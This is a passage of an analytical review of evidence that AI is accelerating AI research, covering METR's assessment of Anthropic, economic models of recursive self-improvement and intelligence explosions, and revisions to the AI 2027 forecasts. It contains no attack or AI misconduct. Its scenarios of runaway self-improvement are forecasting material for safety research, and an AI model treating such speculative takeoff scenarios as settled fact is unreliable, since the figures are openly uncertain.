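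METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

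This reason is plausible, since a list of what makes research faster would help any competitor. But the secrecy means outsiders can check only the benchmark index, the weaker part of the case, and have to trust METR on the rest. The hidden evidence is not decisive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

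METR's staff also neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's work.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much withheld details can matter. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version.

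The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy refers to a doubling in the pace of progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company has to treat progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the withheld evidence, thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

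### Other explanations for the faster progress

A rival explanation is that Anthropic gained a few months of progress once, by training an unusually large model, and that the underlying rate of progress hardly changed. Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new class, larger than the company's Opus models. In Anthropic's analysis, it scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the internal index. That trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the jump equalled about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above the old trend.

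The newer unreleased models are evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit one, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. A jump combined with faster progress is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. That would still be a large acceleration, but some of the 1.9 would come from a jump that Anthropic can't count on repeating.

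A more troublesome explanation, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the public index since progress accelerated in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Nostalgebraist found that this acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

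This fits the timing well, since the faster trend began around October 2025, before Opus 4.5, the first of the agents that changed Karpathy's mind about programming. METR also thinks other factors mattered at that point. If AI now accounts for 80% of the acceleration, either those factors faded at about the time AI's contribution grew, or the total speed-up has risen and the data are too noisy to show it. Either is possible, but Anthropic removed most of METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

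The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to its normal pace.

Results from more models should help distinguish these explanations. If a new training method gave Anthropic a one-time increase in its rate of progress, the rate should now stay at its new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should get faster as the AI improves. But steady progress would not rule out AI assistance as the main cause, because ideas get harder to find, and AI might have to help more each year just to keep the rate constant.

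### The 1.7-times estimate

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The figure follows from METR's two main numbers. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is 0.72, so:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Without AI's help, progress would therefore have been about 1.18 times the old rate. This figure combines an uncertain measurement with a guess. The next table shows how it changes with other estimates of the acceleration, and with an AI share of 50%, about the lowest that could still count as most of the acceleration.

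| Estimate of total acceleration | AI's effect if its share is 80% | AI's effect if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 1.32 times | 1.20 times |
| 1.9 times (main analysis) | 1.72 times | 1.45 times |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52 times | 1.95 times |

The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which would fit the second row better than the third. The AI Futures Project used a speedup of 1.7 times and moved its forecasts to much earlier dates.

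### Faster progress and more productive staff

Making a company's models improve 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making its staff 1.7 times as productive. One reason, Cotra explains, is that better methods provide only part of the growth in effective compute. The rest comes from using more chips. AI tools have not made the supply of chips grow faster, so all of the extra progress has to come from methods. If methods normally provide half of the growth, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate. If they provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

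Second, finding better methods takes compute for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, in another Cobb-Douglas function. If compute stays the same, the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much faster methods are improving, Cotra estimates staff would have to be four to nine times as productive for overall progress to double.

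By the same calculation, for the estimate of 1.7 times faster overall progress to be right, methods would have to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, and staff would have to be four to six times as productive. If staff were only 1.7 times as productive, methods would improve 1.3 times as fast and overall progress would rise by just 15–20%.

Cotra then raises the estimate of the speed-up needed to double progress to perhaps ten times, because months of faster research use up more of the easy ideas and each new one takes more work. Each person's work has to speed up by this much, which a company could not achieve by hiring ten times as many people. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

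In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. This is weak confirmation, however, because the estimate of ten rests on a chain of assumptions and could easily be five or twenty, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In the 2025 trial, programmers thought tasks had taken 20% less time when they had taken 19% more, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would bring 12 down to eight, which would still be enough for the 1.7-times estimate. But nobody has measured how far people misjudge their speed when agents do most of the work.

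## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than every person at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. That machine could design a better one still, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought this would follow "unquestionably", but it follows only if each machine makes a large enough improvement, quickly enough, to keep the process going. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress will slow down even though every machine is better than the last.

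In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought a single team might find a few key insights, after which its AI would improve itself too fast for anyone to catch up. He argued partly from human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species with no rivals. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements, which competitors copy, buy or find for themselves. He agreed that growth could become extremely fast but expected it to be spread across the economy. Most mathematical models leave this dispute out because they treat the whole field as a single research effort.

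### The standard model

Most modellers start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A<sup>r</sup>

A is AI's capability and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r describes how much each gain in capability helps to produce the next. Once A has doubled, it rises 2<sup>r</sup> times as fast as before. But the next doubling is also twice as large, so it takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the last one.

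| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.15 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year | 20 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| Time for all further doublings | No limit | No limit | 3.4 years |

With r = 1.5, the doublings take 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on, and even infinitely many of them add up to only about 3.4. On a graph, the capability curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. Hardly anyone expects capability to become infinite. The asymptote shows only that the equation must stop describing reality before that date. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

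The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

- A is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
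- β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows. Now suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does. The amount of research labour is then the compute available for running AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency of their software, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

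If compute stays fixed, this is the standard model with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the greater difficulty of the next one. For example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3 give r = 1.5, while λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7 give r = 0.8.

The AI researchers in this model become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord (2026) calls the result a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The model probably understates what could happen, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

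Progress that is slowing down can still be very fast. Suppose the switch to AI researchers immediately makes progress ten times as fast, and r is 0.8. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 15% longer than the one before, but progress doesn't fall back to its old pace until after nearly 17 doublings, when software is 100,000 times as efficient. If efficiency had been tripling every year before the switch, this gain would take just under four years instead of ten and a half. So r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but the size of the initial jump may matter more for the first few years.

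### Measuring the returns to software research

To find out whether λ is larger than β, researchers compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. When both grow steadily, the ratio of the first rate to the second equals λ/β, often called the return to research. If this return is above 1, so is r.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the available figures. Staff numbers and experimental compute at the leading companies have each roughly tripled every year. Estimates of how fast methods improve differ much more, and the return to research depends on which one is right:

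| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research if inputs triple each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pre-training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate, which gives a return of exactly 1, the borderline between speeding up and slowing down. The uncertainty is far too large to tell which side of that borderline AI research is on. The figures for inputs are also rough, because companies don't publish what they spend on running AI for their own research, and that spending is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

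Other fields have had much lower returns. In farming and semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Earlier studies of software found mixed results, with returns above 1 in some areas and below 1 in others. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from such evidence that AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns, though the data support little more than the possibility.

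### How fast and how far an explosion might go

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned these estimates into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They modeled what would happen after AI fully automated AI research if the stock of chips stayed the same. Their simulations varied the initial speed-up, the return to research, and how much software could still improve before reaching a limit. They used returns from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

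They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. A year of progress means the recent yearly gain from better software and more compute combined, so better software alone would have to make up for the missing growth in compute. These odds assume that full automation has already happened, and do not include the chance that it takes a long time to reach.

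The limit to how much software can improve is the most speculative part. Davidson interviewed people about how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and by how much, then had others review the results. Readers said the range should be much wider, with more probability on extremely large explosions, and Davidson agreed that this was a fair criticism. The limit could also be lower than expected, in which case an explosion would start quickly but stop early.

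### Whether a shortage of compute would stop it

The derivation of r assumed that research needs only labour, but AI researchers also need compute for experiments. A software intelligence explosion, by definition, uses roughly the chips that already exist. If a million AI researchers have to share the experiments that a thousand people used to run, most of them may have little to do.

How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Economists call two inputs substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With compute fixed, the condition for an explosion changes as follows:

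| Labour and compute are | Elasticity | An explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Above 1 | λ greater than β |
| In between (Cobb-Douglas) | Exactly 1 | λ × labour's share of research greater than β |
| Complements | Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find over time |

If labour and compute are complements, a software intelligence explosion almost certainly won't happen, because it would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. That is very unlikely, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

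The middle case also requires a high return to research. Cotra assumed this case, with labour and compute equally important, when estimating how productive Anthropic's staff would have to be. Labour's share is then one half, so the return to research has to be above 2. Only the highest estimate in the previous section, tenfold a year, gives a return that high.

With more labour, a company could design its experiments better, drop weak ideas before testing them and learn more from small tests. But even the cleverest researchers may have to test some ideas at full scale.

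Whitfill and Wu tried to determine whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the two are substitutes, companies should have bought so much more compute per employee that its share of their spending rose. If they are complements, companies should have kept using them in similar proportions, so compute's share should have fallen with its price.

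The first version of the analysis measures compute in FLOP. By this measure, compute per employee rose much more than the price of compute fell. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest training run. Although each FLOP became cheaper, these experiments needed so much more compute as the runs grew that their cost rose faster than pay. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they could easily have replaced these experiments with labour, they should have spent a growing share on labour instead. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

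The two answers come from the same 27 observations, one per company per year, so the disagreement is about what researchers need compute for. The first version is closer to the truth if experiments of a fixed size stay useful, and the second is closer if experiments have to grow with the best models.

The second estimate also has a serious weakness. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of the amount used for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant over time, but the analysis needs to measure that number. They warn that this could make the result badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's compute for research and development went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimate if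 the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

AI researchers might also get better at predicting from a small test how a method will perform at full size. A company that can learn what it needs from tests a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat this predictive skill as fixed, but if AI kept improving it, the number of useful experiments could grow without new chips.

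A related objection is that better methods may need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that recent advances have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better method makes no difference until a company has enough chips to use it, and an explosion in software would soon stall. Another explanation for the evidence is that companies look for methods that work well at large scale because they expect to have more compute every year. If their compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for different methods.

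### The length of each improvement cycle

A company has to find an improvement, test it, train a new system and put it to work before the gain makes researchers more productive. The standard model omits this delay by treating improvement as continuous. Ord calls the delay the generation time, and shows that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

If every cycle takes at least some fixed minimum time, capability cannot have a vertical asymptote, however much each cycle adds. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 10, and each cycle adds the square of its current capability. It goes from 10 to 110, then to 12,210, then to about 149 million. In the continuous model, this kind of growth (r = 2) becomes infinite at a definite date, but with cycles of fixed length, capability is still finite after any number of cycles.

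An asymptote requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles have to shorten toward zero fast enough that their total length is finite. If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take twice as long as the first. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. If AI researchers ran on the computers they were improving, and the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and the whole series would take four years. But if the cycles last one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit and there is no asymptote.

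Improvements can lead to a vertical asymptote even if each one is smaller than the last, as long as the cycles shorten fast enough and the total gain grows without limit.

Generation times probably can't get close to zero. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but that alone won't keep improving the model for long. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson point out that better methods have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so companies could keep shortening these steps. Ord agrees that this could speed up progress considerably, but expects each step to have some minimum length.

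A strong feedback loop would therefore most naturally produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote. Ord suggests that an explosion might have several phases. Growth would first accelerate as AI shortened the cycle from human speed towards machine speed. Once the cycle could get no shorter, growth would continue at a constant but much higher rate. Finally, it would level off as the software approached its limits.

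Losing the asymptote changes a forecast less than one might expect. If r = 1.5, the first doubling takes one year, and no doubling can take less than a month, then the first eight doublings take just over three years, almost exactly as in the standard model. After that, efficiency doubles every month, which is about a thousandfold growth every ten months. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress in each calendar year.

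Ord's result makes it harder to recognise an explosion from data. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, the standard model implies an asymptote, but the same numbers also fit growth without one. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on how the cycle behaves later. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

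The way people measure capability can also create an asymptote that means little. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI never failed at the kind of task METR tests, however long the task. Such an AI could still be bad at learning new things or having original ideas.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the idea that growth could stay this fast for long enough. His target is an AI that quickly becomes several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and gives five reasons to doubt the rest:

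- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs very strong evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to centuries of accelerating growth, predicted an infinite population in 2026.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
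- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. By Amdahl's law, speeding up nine-tenths of a task makes the whole at most ten times faster.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in compute have brought only steady, linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein structures.

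Thorstad also argues that the best-known philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion don't meet the burden of proof. David Chalmers proposed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main support was a comparison between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who would not have. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that the relationship will hold through many rounds of improvement.

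Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* has a similar problem. He models AI's rate of improvement as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and in one scenario he assumes that the difficulty falls as AI gets more intelligent. This amounts to r = 2 in the standard model. To support the assumption, he argues that computers had doubled in power about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant, because keeping up Moore's law has taken more and more researchers.

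These are good objections to Chalmers and Bostrom, but they are weaker against the newer models, which already represent the growing difficulty of finding ideas as β. Progress can accelerate even when β is large, as long as λ is larger. Thorstad is right that AI researchers won't make the remaining ideas easier to find, but in these models the number of researchers also grows as the software improves.

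Bottlenecks limit an explosion less than they first appear to, because a process that runs only ten times faster would still make a decade of progress in a year. The argument from chess ratings depends on the choice of scale. Ord notes that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Whether intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially is unclear until someone specifies how to measure it.

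*Rebooting the singularity* defends a weaker hypothesis than the one Thorstad attacks, and argues that it is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. This seems the most important reply to Thorstad. He gives strong reasons to doubt that AI will quickly get as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, the comparison Chalmers used. But forecasts of transition speed usually depend on a much smaller step, from AI that matches the best researchers to AI that clearly surpasses them. Thorstad himself acknowledges that diminishing returns build up less over a smaller step. Physical limits on chips also matter less when the gains come from software.

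### Conditions under which the loop fades

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress by itself. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and define it as growth that keeps speeding up even if the number of people and chips stays the same. It requires that the product of three quantities be greater than 1:

- the return to research, which they put at 1
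- how much more research gets done for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- how many points the index rises when software becomes more efficient, which they put at about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain

The second quantity is the least certain. Given the other two, a model that scores one point higher than its predecessor has to increase the company's research effort by at least 15%.

They estimate that the current figure is at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may not have made programmers more productive. If the newer models make staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, productivity rises by about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for half, the figure is about 4%.

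The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If methods are improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed, and if they are improving 2.5-fold, it rises to about 18%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each new point is growing. Their calculation suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it gives little reason to expect that to last.

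Even a loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. AI might speed up only some parts of model development, and the other parts would then limit overall progress. Some improvements also have little room to grow. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary growth spurts, each ending when the easy gains run out.

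The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop only requires AI that is good at improving AI, so AI might improve its own training very quickly while getting better much more slowly at open-ended work. A narrow system could still discover a way to speed up progress on open-ended work.

Another 2026 paper describes the threshold in a way that resembles the spread of a disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements to AI:

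R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvement that more than offsets the added difficulty, so its effects grow from cycle to cycle. If R is below 1, its effects die away.

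In Burtsev's basic model, more money, people or chips speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that there is a self-amplifying loop, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress at first. For the same reason, the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic doesn't by itself show which side of the threshold the company is on. The length of the cycle limits the speed of growth in this model too. If R is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most fourfold a year.

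As software nears the limits of a particular method, σ rises without bound and R falls below 1, which ends the acceleration. A new method could raise the limit and restart the acceleration, so progress might come in several bursts.

Burtsev simulated this for different strengths of feedback. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev set the case without feedback to reach AGI in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and chose the other settings to show different patterns.

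| Illustrative scenario | Strength of feedback (a) | Years from 2026 to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| R always below 1 | 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| R slightly above 1 for a time | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Stronger temporary acceleration | 6 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The pattern is more useful than the numbers. Stronger feedback brings AGI forward by years but shortens the transition after it by decades, because most of its effect comes later. The 72-year transition without feedback depends on an arbitrary choice to put AGI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence 80% of the way there. Moving superintelligence to 70% would shorten it to 32 years.

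Burtsev also simulated several developers learning from one another. In one illustrative case, separate laboratories keep most of their discoveries to themselves, and the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes about six years. In another, developers share freely and the transition takes under three years, even though they put in less effort and none of them would pass the threshold alone. If, as Hanson argued against Yudkowsky, rivals copy most improvements, no single project may get far ahead, but the copying could make the whole field accelerate.

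## The AI 2027 forecasts and their revisions

To get a date from the equations for AI improving AI, forecasters must choose values for how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how far it has to go. The AI Futures Project has published its choices since April 2025 and has revised them several times. Its dates moved later by a year or two, then earlier by two to five years. Much of the shift in both directions came from changes to its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself.

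### The April 2025 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company that has superhuman programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. It has one ending in which the company races ahead and another in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario so that readers would stop mistaking 2027 for the median.

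*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement written with the forecasting company FutureSearch, explained where the date came from. Its milestone was a Superhuman Coder, an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies at that speed for each of its human research engineers.

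Their simpler method extended METR's time horizon. In March 2025 the best model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland guessed that a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of ten working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Ten working years is about 20,000 hours, so the horizon had to double a little over 16 times. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, and Lifland gave two curves a 45% chance each:

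- Exponential growth. Every doubling takes 4.5 months, so the whole climb takes about 73 months and ends in spring 2031.
- Superexponential growth. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the climb takes about 37 months and ends in spring 2028.

The simulation added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted time because AI would speed up research along the way. Over many runs with different inputs, Lifland's median was 2027.

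The other method began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on it, then how long AI would need to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. For example, Lifland allowed six months for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback, and FutureSearch allowed 18. This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After accounting for what both models left out, the forecasters settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033.

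### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at its superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, the same kind of asymptote as in the standard model with r above 1. Its date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start, or on how capable a Superhuman Coder has to be. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date was still mid-2026. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the 10% figure, yet the forecasters had given it no range of uncertainty.

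Titotal also fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. A different problem with the RE-Bench method was that the supplement fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation did not use it. The simulation used the forecasters' own guesses for when AI would master the benchmark.

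The code also had a bug that made the simulated AI speed up research far too much and far too early. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast once there is a Superhuman Coder. Halfway there, the forecasters meant research to be 1.87 times as fast, but their code made it 3.06 times as fast.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted several of these points and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the bug alone moved the median by about nine months. Together, the corrections moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs, and lowered the estimated chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

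The AI 2027 forecasters kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and the horizon can become infinite with finite compute only if it grows faster than exponentially. This is a good argument that the curve must steepen eventually, but it doesn't show that the steepening had begun when the horizon was 15 minutes, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. The next year's data didn't settle the matter. A doubling time of 4.5 months implies roughly sixfold growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon only about fourfold.

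Titotal declined to offer a rival model and advised people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that people can't avoid making assumptions about when AGI will arrive, for example when deciding whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right, provided readers can tell which parts are intuition, which was hard to do in April 2025.

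### The December 2025 model

At the end of 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. It simulates progress in three stages: AI automates coding, then research taste, and then AI researchers improve AI until they reach superintelligence.

The model estimates when the first stage will end from the amount of effective compute needed to develop an Automated Coder. Nobody can measure that amount directly, so the forecasters infer it from time horizons. They estimate how the horizon rises with effective compute, choose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches it. The simulation then calculates when a company will have that much effective compute, given the growth in its chips and staff and the help it gets from AI.

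Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. More coding labour lets a company run more experiments, while better taste makes each experiment more useful. An AI that codes perfectly but chooses experiments badly would therefore be an Automated Coder but not a Superhuman AI Researcher. By August 2026 Lifland estimated that the researchers with the best taste get about four times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher.

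According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, evidence about this speedup led the group to move its dates sharply earlier.

### Five sets of dates

The table gives the median dates of the two forecasters who have taken part throughout. The milestone differs between rows because the group changed which one it emphasised.

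| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 2028 for AGI | 2030 for a Superhuman Coder | Original forecast |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 for an Automated Coder | 2032 for an Automated Coder | Less help from AI before coding is fully automatic |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 for an Automated Coder | Mid-2030 for an Automated Coder | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
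| August 2026 | End of 2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher | Slightly earlier than in April for an Automated Coder | New ways to date the Automated Coder, with similar results |
| November 2026 | During 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

A Superhuman Coder is somewhat harder to build than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder still. Lifland's last revision is therefore larger than the roughly three years between the dates.

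The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April 2026 change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

By a rough calculation, going from the one-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 to three working years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace. The new pace shortens this by about 19 months, to 50, and lowering the requirement to one working year shortens it by another six, to 44. Even then, extrapolating at a constant pace gives a date of autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The rest of the difference comes from the model's assumptions that horizons will grow superexponentially and that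 AI will help with the research.

By August the group had grown unhappy with basing its forecast on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift" (how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers), and gave uplift the most weight.

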